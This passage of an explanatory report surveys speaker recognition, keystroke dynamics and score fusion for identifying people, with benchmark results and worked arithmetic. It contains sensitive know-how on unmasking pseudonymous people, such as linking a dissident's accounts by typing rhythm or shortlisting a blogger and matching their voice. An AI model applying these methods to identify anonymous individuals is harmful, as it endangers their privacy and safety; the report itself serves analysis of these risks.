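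A neural network then processes the rows. Li and colleagues started with a network of about 600 million parameters that had learned general patterns of speech from 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio in 143 languages. They trained it further to identify which of more than 100,000 speakers had produced each clip. In this training, the right speaker had to score higher than the others by a set margin, which has much the same effect as contrastive learning does on texts.

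The network still produces one row per slice, so a longer clip gives more rows. Pooling merges the rows by taking a weighted average and a standard deviation of each column over time. A final layer then turns the result into an embedding of 256 numbers, whatever the length of the clip.

A system can compare two recordings with different words, such as a voicemail about a broken boiler and a lecture on tax law. Researchers call this text-independent recognition. It works because pooling discards the order of the sounds and each speaker's training clips contained many different sentences.

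To compare two embeddings a and b, the system usually computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 256, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

A raw score of, say, 0.6 has no fixed meaning, because noise and short clips also lower scores. Calibration converts it into a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that many forensic scientists prefer to report. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, calculated it as

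LLR = a × score + b + language adjustment + source adjustment

and fitted a, b and the adjustments to pairs whose answers they knew. The system accepts the pair if the LLR is above a threshold. For one of its two thresholds, NIST (2024) assumes that one pair in 100 is a true match and that both kinds of error cost the same. The odds against a match are then 99 to 1, so the LLR has to exceed log 99, or about 4.6.

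Calibration is easy to get wrong. When Villalba and colleagues calibrated their best single model on 20 speakers they had already used to adapt it, it scored 1.04 on NIST's measure, where lower is better and a system that rejects every pair scores 1. Calibrating on speakers not used for adaptation lowered the score to 0.395. Someone who downloads a good model and guesses at a threshold could easily end up with a bad system.

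### Celebrity videos and telephone calls

The usual test, VoxCeleb1, has over 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates on VoxCeleb1's original list of pairs of 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network. Li and colleagues reached 0.12% on that list and 0.55% on a list of harder pairs, with a network that had also trained on YouTube speech. A version of their network trained only on Chinese data had an equal error rate of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection that mixes genres.

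NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, most recently in 2024, according to *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis* (Odyssey 2026). That round used videos and phone calls to friends and family, in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Reference samples contain 10 to 60 seconds of speech and test clips 5 to 60 seconds. The test never compares a man's voice with a woman's, which removes the pairs that are easiest to tell apart. Villalba and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and MIT had an equal error rate of 5.96% with the training data NIST prescribed and 3.60% with data of their choice. NIST bars teams from publicly comparing their results with those of named rivals, so 3.60% may not be the best result.

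Those two tests involved different systems, so *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison. It reports that one publicly available network had an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb1's original list and 8.06% on NIST's pairs, more than ten times as high.

Part of the reason is that NIST's phone recordings have 8,000 samples per second, which preserves only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Phone networks also compress speech. Barahona and colleagues trained another network on YouTube audio they had degraded to resemble phone calls. Its error was slightly lower on NIST's pairs, at 7.59%, but higher on VoxCeleb1, at 2.42%.

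Errors also increase when the two recordings are of different kinds. In a later analysis, Villalba and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.98% when both came from the same type of source and 3.77% when one was a phone call and the other a video. Someone trying to match a leaked call to a video of a conference talk would face the second case. A change of language raised the rate less, from 3.16% to 3.59%. Embeddings retain traces of the language spoken, so recordings of a bilingual person in two languages can seem less alike. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) describes how to correct for this by finding the directions in the embedding that vary with language and removing them.

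Short clips contain few different sounds, so their embeddings depend more on which sounds the person made. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested a network on four-second clips and got an error rate of 1.60%. Its published rate on full clips was 0.29%, though other differences between the tests may have contributed to the gap. Further training lowered the four-second rate to 0.35%. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.3% on one-second clips, even with a method that more than halved the error.

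Borodin and colleagues also distorted the VoxCeleb1 clips in 26 ways, using noise, filters and compression. The original network's error rate on these clips was 7.21%, and further training that included similar distortions reduced it to 1.99%. The distortions were artificial, and the team leaves real phone and internet calls to future work.

More reference speech does not always help much. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) found that some systems did better with three 10-second reference clips than with three 60-second ones. Half a minute of a named person's speech may therefore be enough to enrol them.

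### One caller or a whole archive

A bank checking a caller's voice makes one comparison. Searching an archive of podcasts, talks and calls for an unknown voice may take thousands of comparisons, and the search is open-set, meaning the speaker may not be in the archive.

The archive also needs preparation. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (Loweimi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system for 12,594 BBC videos from Northern Ireland, 409 hours in all, made between 1948 and 1979. The software first works out who spoke when, a step called diarisation, and averages the embeddings of each speaker's segments, optionally giving longer segments more weight. It then compares the target voice with every speaker in each file and ranks the files by their highest similarity score. Putting a name to a voice is a separate problem. The BBC's descriptions sometimes mention people who appear in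 a film but never speak, so a good match can still lead to the wrong name.

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *VoxBlink2*, measured how well a system identifies speakers as the number of enrolled voices grows. Half of the people they searched for were enrolled. The table shows how often the system named the right person, in per cent, at different false alarm rates. A false alarm is a search for someone who isn't enrolled that returns a name.

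| People in the gallery | Reference clips per person | System always gives a name | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| 600 | 1 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 68.8 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 88.1 | 66.4 | 20.7 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 96.7 | 87.1 | 24.9 |

The network in this test had an equal error rate of 1.02% on VoxCeleb1, so newer networks should do better. In the third row, with 1% false alarms, at most 88% of the names the system gives will be right if one in ten of the unknown voices belongs to someone in the gallery, and at most 6% if one in a thousand does.

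Problems in the data may partly explain the collapse in the last column. Using five reference clips instead of one helps a lot at a 1% false alarm rate but hardly at all at 0.1%, which suggests that a few supposed strangers matched someone in the gallery very strongly. These could be people with two YouTube channels, or mislabeled clips. The test clips came from a cleaned version of an older collection in which a small manual check found correct labels for only 72% of speakers. A face recognition model with a far lower error rate also did about as badly in the largest gallery. Lin and colleagues, however, suspect that both models had too little training data.

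Tests from 2026 either search large archives or include speakers who are missing from the archive, but not both. Borodin and colleagues searched a collection of 134,697 clips, and on average 74% of the top results were by the right speaker. The figure rose to 77% when they re-ranked the results to correct for "hubs", embeddings that turn up near the top of many unrelated searches. If the same happens with real archives, a few people whose voices act as hubs will attract most of the false matches. The test scored only the ranking, so it didn't measure whether the software could detect that a speaker was missing.

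The same team's nearest match was right over 99.9% of the time on VoxCeleb1, but that figure is probably somewhat inflated. Several clips there often come from one video, so software can match the microphone and the room as well as the voice. An earlier open-set benchmark, *VoxWatch* (2023), joined the clips from each video to prevent this.

Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) did include strangers in *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation*. They assembled 300 artificial meetings from audiobook readings, with 150 enrolled voices and 200 others, and found that merging two people during diarisation does more harm than splitting one person into two. The identification step can sometimes reunite a split speaker, but an embedding made from two people's speech represents neither of them. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) adds 84 real Korean meetings with 53 enrolled people, in which nearly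 a quarter of the segments came from people who were not enrolled. Results from galleries this small are a better guide to labelling office transcripts than to searching a podcast archive.

### Clues other than identity

A voice also carries information about the speaker's sex, age and accent, which can shorten a list of suspects, as traits estimated from a walk can. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested audio language models, which take sound as well as text, on over 22,000 clips. The models identified the speaker's sex correctly up to 93% of the time and could also infer social characteristics. Written descriptions of voices are a weaker guide. In *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026), a system searched 1,000 English speakers for the one who matched a description. It ranked the right speaker first 5% of the time and in the top ten 27.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% and 1% by chance.

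If there is a gallery of known voices to compare the recording with, clues such as the speaker's sex add less than it might seem. Excluding women halves a mixed pool, but a speaker recognition system seldom confuses a man with a woman, so most of the false matches remain.

Even if software disguises a speaker's voice, someone can transcribe the speech and analyse its style for clues to the speaker's identity. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) does this with LUAR, the writing-style network.

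### Whether chatbots name voices

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that processes sound directly, in 2024, and its *GPT-4o System Card* includes speaker identification among the risks the company evaluated. Under the rule quoted by Willison (2024), the model refuses to identify someone from their voice but may still name the person associated with a famous quotation. GPT-4o mostly followed this rule in *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, refusing 89.5% of the speaker recognition questions. It answered the rest correctly, so it could probably have answered some of the questions it refused, though it may have answered only the easy ones.

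Other audio models seem to be less capable and less guarded. *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested three of them on describing what a particular speaker in a recording was talking about. They described the right speaker in 6–16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. In the HearSay tests, most models almost never refused to infer physical traits.

A chatbot's refusal to identify a voice mainly protects people from users who have no reference recordings and rely on the model to recognise a well-known voice. Borodin and colleagues and Li and colleagues have published their trained networks, which have no built-in refusals, so anyone with recordings labelled with speakers' names can use them to identify a voice.

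### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software can produce new speech that sounds like a particular person. In 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E needed only a three-second sample of the person's voice. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that advanced cloning systems can impersonate speakers to audio models. Dedicated recognition systems have a similar weakness, since they compare voices using speaker embeddings, which developers of cloning software commonly use to measure how close a copy is.

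A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of a match, that the same person made both recordings or that two different people did. It doesn't include a third possibility, that one recording is a clone of the person's voice. Suppose that, before any comparison, investigators think a recording is four times as likely to be the suspect's real speech as a clone of the suspect's voice. If a clone scores as high as the real voice, a match doesn't change those odds, so the probability that the suspect spoke can't exceed 80%, however high the score.

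How much this matters depends on who is speaking. Someone with hours of public recordings has a voice that is easy to clone, and may have enemies with a reason to do it. That also gives them grounds to claim that a genuine recording is fake. A junior accountant could make the same claim less plausibly, because few people would bother to clone their voice, although three seconds of a voicemail greeting might be enough to do it. In either case, investigators need evidence of where the recording came from, such as the phone company's record of the call or the original file from the device that made it, because better voice comparison can't settle whether the recording is genuine.

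## Identifying people by typing rhythm

Keystroke dynamics, the measurement of typing rhythm, works only if software times the keys while the person is typing, because a typed message doesn't preserve the typist's rhythm the way a voicemail preserves the speaker's voice. It needs no special equipment, since any program that receives the letters can also record when each key goes down and comes up.

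### From key presses to an embedding

The two basic measurements are the hold time, from pressing a key to releasing it, and the gap, from releasing one key to pressing the next. The gap is negative when a typist presses the next key before releasing the previous one. In this invented example, two people and then an unknown person type "memo". Times are in milliseconds.

| Measurement | Ana | Ben | Unknown |
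|---|---|---|---|
| Hold m | 110 | 70 | 105 |
| Gap m–e | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Hold e | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Gap e–m | 60 | 85 | 45 |
| Hold m | 105 | 75 | 110 |
| Gap m–o | −20 | 65 | −10 |
| Hold o | 100 | 70 | 90 |

Ana and Ben both take 490 milliseconds to type the word, so speed alone would not distinguish them. But Ana holds her keys longer and presses the last key before releasing the previous one. On average, each measurement in the unknown sample differs from Ana's by 9 milliseconds and from Ben's by 34, so the sample fits Ana better.

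This direct comparison suits passwords, where the same keys come up in the same order. An email and a forum post have few key sequences in common. In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to compare different texts. For each key, the network receives the hold time, the gap before the next key, the time between the two presses, the time between the two releases and a number identifying the key. For Ana's first "m", the four times would be 0.110, 0.040, 0.150 and 0.135 seconds. Fifty keystrokes make a grid of 50 rows and five columns. The network processes the rows in order, updating a running summary, and outputs an embedding of 128 numbers.

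Training uses the triplet loss, as in gait recognition. The system checks a new sample by averaging the distances between the sample's embedding and those of the person's reference sentences. With five reference sentences of 50 keystrokes each, the equal error rate was 2.2%, compared with 10.8% for a network trained to sort typists into a fixed list of people.

### What TypeNet achieved

The training data came from an online typing test run by Aalto University in Finland. About 168,000 people memorised 15 English sentences, one at a time, and typed each as quickly and accurately as they could on a physical keyboard. The team trained TypeNet on 68,000 of them and tested it on the other 100,000. They trained a separate version on 30,000 phone users and tested it on 30,000 others. The table shows equal error rates, in per cent, for 1,000 test subjects.

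| Keystrokes per sentence | Reference sentences | Physical keyboard | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 8.6 | 14.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

Sequences longer than about 70 keystrokes brought little improvement, but the sentences had at most 70 characters, so the test could hardly have shown any benefit from longer ones. The phone results are worse partly because people hold phones differently and move about. The phone embeddings also depended somewhat on which words people typed, so part of the phone system's success may come from recognising similar text.

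When Acien and colleagues raised the number of test subjects from 1,000 to 100,000, TypeNet's equal error rate on physical keyboards rose by only about a twentieth. They took this as a sign that TypeNet could work "at an Internet scale". That holds for logins, but in a search through 100,000 people, a false match rate of 2.2% would produce about 2,200 false matches.

The same paper's identification test better shows how well typing rhythm can unmask someone. It compared five sentences by an unknown typist with ten from each of 1,000 people. On physical keyboards, the right person ranked first in 67.4% of searches and in the top 50 in 99.8%. On phones, the figures were 25.5% and 87.5%. Removing candidates from other countries raised the first-place rate on physical keyboards to 84.0%. The test was closed-set, meaning the unknown typist was always one of the 1,000 people.

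### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

Research groups had been testing their systems on different data, which made the results hard to compare. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest created to fix this, using the Aalto recordings. It has 15,000 test subjects on physical keyboards and 5,000 on phones, none of whom appear in the supplied training data. Each subject has five reference sentences and ten test sentences, with a median length of 48 keystrokes. The software also compares each subject with 20 sentences by strangers, half of them by people of the same sex and age group.

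The winning team, from Buenos Aires, had an equal error rate of 3.33% on physical keyboards and 3.61% on phones. Its model runs the timings through two parallel networks. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) describes this design.

The contest winner's 3.33% error rate isn't directly comparable with TypeNet's 2.2%. The contest's ranking uses one threshold for everybody, while TypeNet's figure is an average of error rates calculated at the best threshold for each person. With personal thresholds, the winner's error rate drops to 0.77%, and that of the organisers' own entry drops from 6.76% to 2.71%. An operator can set one threshold in advance, but finding the best one for each person takes many scored comparisons for that person.

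On physical keyboards, the winner ranked the right person first 98% of the time and the organisers' entry 90%, with only 20 sentences by strangers to rule out. TypeNet, which used the same kind of network as the organisers' entry and had more typing to work from, ranked the right person first 67% of the time among 1,000 people.

The contest's other error rates allow a rough estimate for larger pools. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the winning model missed 44% of true matches on physical keyboards and 64% on phones. At 1%, it missed 12% on physical keyboards. If the typist is in the pool and the system compares each person once, the share of flagged people who are the typist would be as follows.

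| People in the pool | Keyboard, 1% false matches | Keyboard, 0.1% false matches | Phone, 0.1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 36% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Longer samples would improve these odds. The odds would be worse in a real search, because every Aalto volunteer typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The volunteers were also mostly Americans and native English speakers who chose to take an online typing test.

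### Later, and on another keyboard

Matching people by typing rhythm becomes less accurate over time, an effect that is now fairly well measured. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks, and compared four matching methods on people the software had not trained on. Within the same week, the best method had an equal error rate of 14.6% and the worst 27.2%. Seven weeks later, these rates were 25.5% and 37.1%. Every method's error rose with each extra week, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

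These rates start much higher than TypeNet's because a password has only 6 to 12 characters and each network trained on about 51 people. The team also didn't tune its neural networks, so better ones could do better. These limits explain the steady rise less well. By contrast, fingerprint recognition lost little accuracy in an earlier study, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, that followed more than 15,000 people for up to twelve years.

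People are also harder to identify from everyday typing than from sentences they copy. Acien and colleagues ran TypeNet, without retraining, on recordings of 91 people using their computers normally over two and a half years. The equal error rate was 26.8% with 50 keystrokes per sample, and 17.2% with 150 keystrokes and twice as many reference samples. It was much lower, at 7.6%, on recordings of 147 other people, collected over 28 days, when they answered questions in their own words.

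Changing devices causes further errors. In *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise 114 people on a tablet mainly from how they typed on a phone. Their software learns how each person's timings shift between the two devices and uses this to convert the phone data. It reached an equal error rate of 14.2% on samples of 150 keystrokes, better than two earlier methods. But the conversion also needed some of the same person's typing on the tablet, which someone unmasking a stranger would not have.

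### Who can record the rhythm

A web page needs no special permission to record when a visitor presses and releases keys, and Aalto University collected its recordings through a web page. A forum's operator, and any company whose script runs on the page, can therefore time members' keystrokes in the reply box, while other readers see only the finished post. Stragapede and colleagues suggest using typing rhythm to link accounts that belong to one person, for example to find people who harass others under several names. The same method would link a dissident's two accounts, and if one is in the dissident's legal name, the operator can use its typing data to identify who writes under the other.

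A web page receives only what people type into it, but software on a work computer can log keystrokes in every program. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing a tool to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The tool also takes some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Meta says it will not use the data for performance reviews. Any employer with such a log could also time the keystrokes, and would know whose login each recording belongs to, which matters in a leak inquiry.

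Remote desktop software sends key presses to a distant computer as they happen, so the owner of that computer also receives the typist's rhythm, though network delays blur it. Encryption hides the letters from anyone watching the connection, but it doesn't hide when each packet of data is sent. The error rates above come from timings taken on the typist's own device, so they are a poor guide to how accurately either observer could identify the typist.

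A printed letter, a PDF or a leaked memo contains no key timings, so someone who has only the document has to rely on its style, its content and any records the file or printer left.

### Mouse, touch and the bank's question

People also differ in how they move a mouse, scroll and swipe. IBM's *What is behavioral biometrics?* lists cursor speed, swipe pressure, the part of the screen a person uses, their dominant hand and the angle at which they hold the phone. Apps can therefore collect more than typing rhythm, and systems that combine several signals have performed well in tests on small groups. Acien and colleagues cite one that combined eight smartphone signals and, from three seconds of use, accepted 82% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.1% in a test with 37 participants. Another, which added motion sensors to key timings, had an equal error rate below 0.05% among 50 people.

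In the consumer column *Your bank already knows it's you, by the way you type*, Komando (2026) writes that major banks monitor typing, swiping and phone handling to catch fraud. Biometric Update also names financial institutions among the users of such tools. Komando's claim that a thief can't fake a customer's rhythms is too strong, because at the winning model's equal error rate in the Keystroke Verification Challenge, about one stranger in 30 would pass without trying to fake anything.

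Banks can still use a signal this weak because they ask whether the person typing is the same customer as last time. That takes one comparison, and a customer who is wrongly rejected need only enter an extra security code. Suppose thieves make 100 of a million logins. With a lenient threshold, the winning model would accept 10% of strangers and reject only 0.51% of genuine users. The bank would ask 90 of the thieves and about 5,100 customers for a code. Fewer than 2% of the people asked would be thieves, but the bank would have stopped most of the fraud. Using the same threshold to search for an unknown typist among 1,000 people would flag about 100 innocent people.

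Account takeover also tends to produce large changes in behavior. IBM's examples are a customer who has always used a mouse and suddenly uses a touchscreen, and cursor movements that turn robotic because a bot has taken over. A system can detect these changes without identifying the intruder.

### When the rhythm changes or is missing

A change in posture alone can stop a phone from recognising someone by their typing. Acien and colleagues cite a study by Crawford and Ahmadzadeh in which software that had to recognise people across sitting, standing and walking did only slightly better than guessing, unless it first detected which of these the person was doing. Tiredness, a cut finger or a wrist splint should also alter the timing of keystrokes, but the Aalto recordings can't show by how much because each person typed in only one session.

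People type familiar letter sequences faster, so their typing rhythm depends partly on the languages they know. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that software could tell native English speakers from speakers of four other languages with a balanced accuracy of 71%, where guessing gives 50%. When choosing among all five languages, it scored 45%, against 20% by chance. Typing can therefore reveal something about a person's background even when there is no known person to match them with. A bilingual person's English reference data may also fit their French typing badly. The Aalto tests used only English sentences, so they did not test matching across languages.

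Pasted text registers as one paste, with no rhythm for the letters in it. Dictation replaces typing with speech, so the dictation service may receive a voice recording instead. A phone's predictive keyboard can insert a whole word after two taps. Text from an AI assistant has no human typing rhythm either, although the assistant's website could time how the user types the request. Schools and others who want proof that a person wrote their own work can use this difference between typed and generated text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) is about checking authorship from the way a text was typed.

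Having an AI assistant rewrite a post disguises its style, but someone who then retypes the result into a web form may still be recognisable by their typing rhythm, as the Aalto volunteers were when they copied other people's sentences. Pasting the post removes the rhythm but doesn't change the style. Software that adds random delays between keystrokes can also blur the rhythm.

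## Combining several signals

Many people leave more than one signal at a time. An anonymous guest on a video podcast provides a face, a voice and a way of moving, and a website's operator can record both what visitors write and how they type it. Score fusion merges the match scores of several signals into one decision. It can turn several mediocre signals into a good one, as long as they don't all make errors on the same people.

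### How scores add up

Two systems rarely score on the same scale, so a 0.6 from a voice system and a 14 from a gait system can't go straight into one sum. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), a study of recognition from the area around the eyes, describes the usual remedy. Software first calibrates each score into a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), as in speaker recognition, because an LLR means the same thing whichever system it came from. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

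total LLR = LLR₁ + LLR₂ + … + LLRₙ

Suppose a voice score is 20 times as likely if one person made both recordings as if two people did, and a gait score is 5 times as likely. Together they are 100 times as likely, because their log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) add up to log 20 + log 5 = 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6. If only one pair in 100 is a true match, neither score alone is enough to accept the pair, but the two together are barely enough. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) notes that an LLR of 0 supports neither explanation, so a system can enter 0 for a missing signal and use the rest.

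A simple model shows how much fusion can gain. Assume that a signal's scores follow a bell curve for pairs of strangers and another, equally wide, for pairs from the same person. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The two error rates are equal at the threshold halfway between the centres, so

equal error rate = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An equal error rate of 10% corresponds to d = 2.56, because a tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its centre.

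In this model, a score of x (measured from the strangers' centre) has an LLR of d·x − d²/2. Adding LLRs therefore weights each signal by its own d. The centres of the summed scores are d₁² + d₂² + … apart, and their standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives the combined separation:

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Two signals that each have a d of 2.56 combine to a d of 3.62, and Φ(−1.81) is 3.5%. The table continues the calculation and also shows the share of true matches the system would accept at a false match rate of one in a million.

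| Independent signals, each with 10% equal error | d | Equal error rate | True matches accepted at 1 in 1,000,000 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.62 | 3.5% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.44 | 1.3% | 38% |
| 4 | 5.13 | 0.5% | 65% |

The last column matters most for a large search. In a group of 100,000 people that includes the one sought, combining four such signals would identify that person 65% of the time, and 87% of the matches flagged over many searches would be correct. These figures depend on the far tails of the curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the model, so the true figures could be much worse.

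### Overlapping signals and weak ones

Real signals are seldom independent. Two tall men may sound alike and also have similar builds, so a voice system and a gait system can confuse the same pair. If two equally good signals have correlation ρ, both among strangers and among true matches, their combined separation is

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Two signals that each have an equal error rate of 10% give a combined rate of 3.5% if they are independent and 6.9% if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the second signal adds nothing.

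Adding a weak signal can also make the result worse. If one signal has an equal error rate of 10% and an independent one has 40%, combining them with the right weights lowers the rate only to 9.6%. Simply averaging their scores raises it to 13.9%, because the noisier signal gets as much weight as the better one. In this model, averaging increases the error whenever the second signal's equal error rate is above about 30%. The usual protection is to learn the weights by logistic regression on pairs of samples known to come from the same person or from different people.

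Farhadipour, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition*, measured such a loss in software they trained to recognise 1,429 people by face, voice and upper-body motion in webcam conversations. Using motion alone, the software identified 99.9% of clips correctly for people whose training and test clips came from one session, but 68% for people whose clips came from separate sessions. It had probably learned the camera angle and the room along with the person. Adding motion to voice lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.0%, while adding it to face and voice together raised accuracy from 99.1% to 99.5%.

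Their software estimates how reliable each signal is in each clip and weights it accordingly. In a version without three of the other components, adding motion to face and voice left accuracy unchanged at 96.7%. When the team also removed the reliability estimates, adding motion lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 89.9%. The drop is small, but it is in the direction we would expect from the arithmetic.

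### Face, body and gait in one video

The largest tests of combined signals come from BRIAR, the US intelligence programme for recognising people at long range. Liu and colleagues combined the face, gait and body-shape scores from their FarSight system. The table compares the combined result with the best single signal, in per cent.

| Measure | Best single signal, face visible | All three, face visible | Best single signal, face unusable | All three, face unusable |
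|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 0.1% | 66.4 (face) | 83.1 | 61.2 (gait) | 65.0 |
| Right person among the top 20 | 93.2 (gait) | 95.5 | 90.6 (gait) | 91.0 |
| Right person named, when 1% of searches for absent people return a name | 42.9 (face) | 55.1 | 21.7 (gait) | 30.7 |

Fusion clearly helps when the face is visible, but far less than it would if the signals were independent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, body shape alone accepted 55.4% of true pairs, and the three signals together accepted 83.1%. The bell-curve model predicts that three independent signals of the same individual accuracy would together accept 99.8%. That model is crude for such varied footage, but overlap between the signals probably explains much of the gap. All three scores come from the same clip, so turbulent air or a steep camera angle damages them all, and the gait and body-shape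 networks both use the walker's build.

If a camera films 10,000 passers-by, five of whom are in the gallery, the fused system would on average find about three of the five, compared with one for gait alone, but it would not reduce the number of false matches.

*A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) explains that face, gait and body models fail in different conditions, so FarSight estimates the quality of each signal and adjusts its weight. Compared with plain score fusion, this raised the share of true pairs accepted from 77.8% to 81.0% on an older version of the test, and cut the share of people missed in the open-set search from 49.1% to 42.9%. When the face was unusable, the share of true pairs accepted barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6%.

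NIST also tested FarSight on BRIAR videos in 2025. FarSight missed 32% of the people in the gallery when 1% of searches for people absent from the gallery returned a name. The system from STR, the other team left in the programme's third phase, missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The gallery held only one frontal photograph of each person, which doesn't show how someone walks, so this result presumably reflects FarSight's face recognition more than its combination of signals.

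Fusion contributes even less when one signal has almost disappeared. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, took a body-recognition network and used BRIAR footage to train a second network to judge which frames it could recognise. They then tried both on security video from two sites outside BRIAR. Their fused score is

s = γ₀ + γ_f × face score + γ_b × body score

with weights that they fitted on other people from the same sites. A missing score counts as zero. At the harder site, the median face was 16 pixels tall. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is higher when clips of the right person come nearer the top of the ranking. Body alone scored 26.28 and face and body together 26.37. Giving more weight to the frames in which the body was most recognisable did far more, raising the fused score from 24.27 to 26.37.

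Komaty and colleagues, whose border-crossing recordings include both the faces and the walks of the same volunteers, leave fusing the two to future work.

### Face and voice

Face and voice are better suited to fusion, because one comes from the picture and the other from the sound. *Automatic Quality Assessment for Audio-Visual Verification Systems* (2020) describes an entry to NIST's 2019 speaker recognition test, which included video. On the evaluation set, the two signals separately had equal error rates of 2.65% and 2.21%, and adding their LLRs reduced the rate to 0.66%. In the bell-curve model, two independent signals with those error rates would reach about 0.26%. On a harder development set, adding the LLRs reduced the rate from 8.33% to 3.99%.

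Farhadipour and colleagues tested the same kind of fusion on VoxCeleb1's 1,251 celebrities. They identified 99.4% of clips by face alone, 99.4% by voice alone and 99.9% by both. Combining the two cut wrong answers from about six in a thousand to one. The test was closed-set, meaning every clip was of one of those celebrities.

### Typing and writing style

Researchers have combined typing with writing style mostly to check that the person at a keyboard is still the one who logged in. In *Multi-modal decision fusion for continuous authentication*, Fridman, Stolerman and colleagues (2014) hired temporary staff to write blog posts and article summaries for a week in an office with identical laptops. They kept the data of the 67 people who were active for at least 15 hours. Nine of their detectors measured mouse use, two key timing and one writing style.

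Each detector votes on whether the user is genuine, and the system weights the vote by the detector's record. A "yes" counts for

log((1 − false non-match rate) / false match rate)

A detector that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions gets a weight of log 9, or 2.2. One that is wrong 40% of the time gets log 1.5, or 0.4, so it would take six of the weaker detectors to outvote the stronger one. This weighting assumes that the detectors err independently, which is doubtful when nine of them track the same mouse movements.

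The study's 2015 journal abstract gives error rates below 1% after 30 seconds of activity. Writing style probably contributed little to this. The staff pressed a key about once every eight seconds, and the style detector needed at least 100 characters in a window to make a decision, and more at stricter settings. The abstract also counts eleven detectors, which is the total without the style detector.

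In *Continuous Authentication with Cognition-centric Text Production and Revision Features* (2014), Locklear, Govindarajan and colleagues ran a larger and harder test, in which 486 volunteers composed answers to questions in two sessions on different days. For each burst of typing between pauses, the researchers measured vocabulary, parts of speech, corrections and pause lengths, and combined these with key timings. The equal error rate was 13.37% with 30 seconds of typing and 4.55% with three and a half minutes. Word choice and typing rhythm thus complement each other, though a forum operator who wanted to link two accounts would need several minutes of typing from each.

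*Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (Fridman and Weber, 2015) combined writing style with app use, web browsing and location for 200 phone users over at least 30 days. The equal error rate was 5% after one minute and 1% after 30 minutes. Location contributed most, although phones recorded it least often, so the result reflects people's movements more than their writing.

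### Narrowing the pool in steps

A single video shows a face, a body and a walk that obviously belong to the same person. Writing and speech usually turn up in different places, and an investigator can start with text to narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then use a recording to confirm one name on it.

Suppose a pseudonymous blogger has also given a podcast interview without being named. An investigator could use the blog's text to draw up a shortlist of possible authors, then compare the interview with recordings of their voices. In Zhang and Zhang's test on news articles, an agent with a database of journalists put the real author on a shortlist of 20 for 78% of articles, and on a shortlist of 100 for 93%. Without the database, the figure for a shortlist of 100 fell to 21%. Lin and colleagues' voice system, with 60 enrolled speakers, named the right one 93% of the time when set so that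 1% of searches for speakers who weren't enrolled returned a name.

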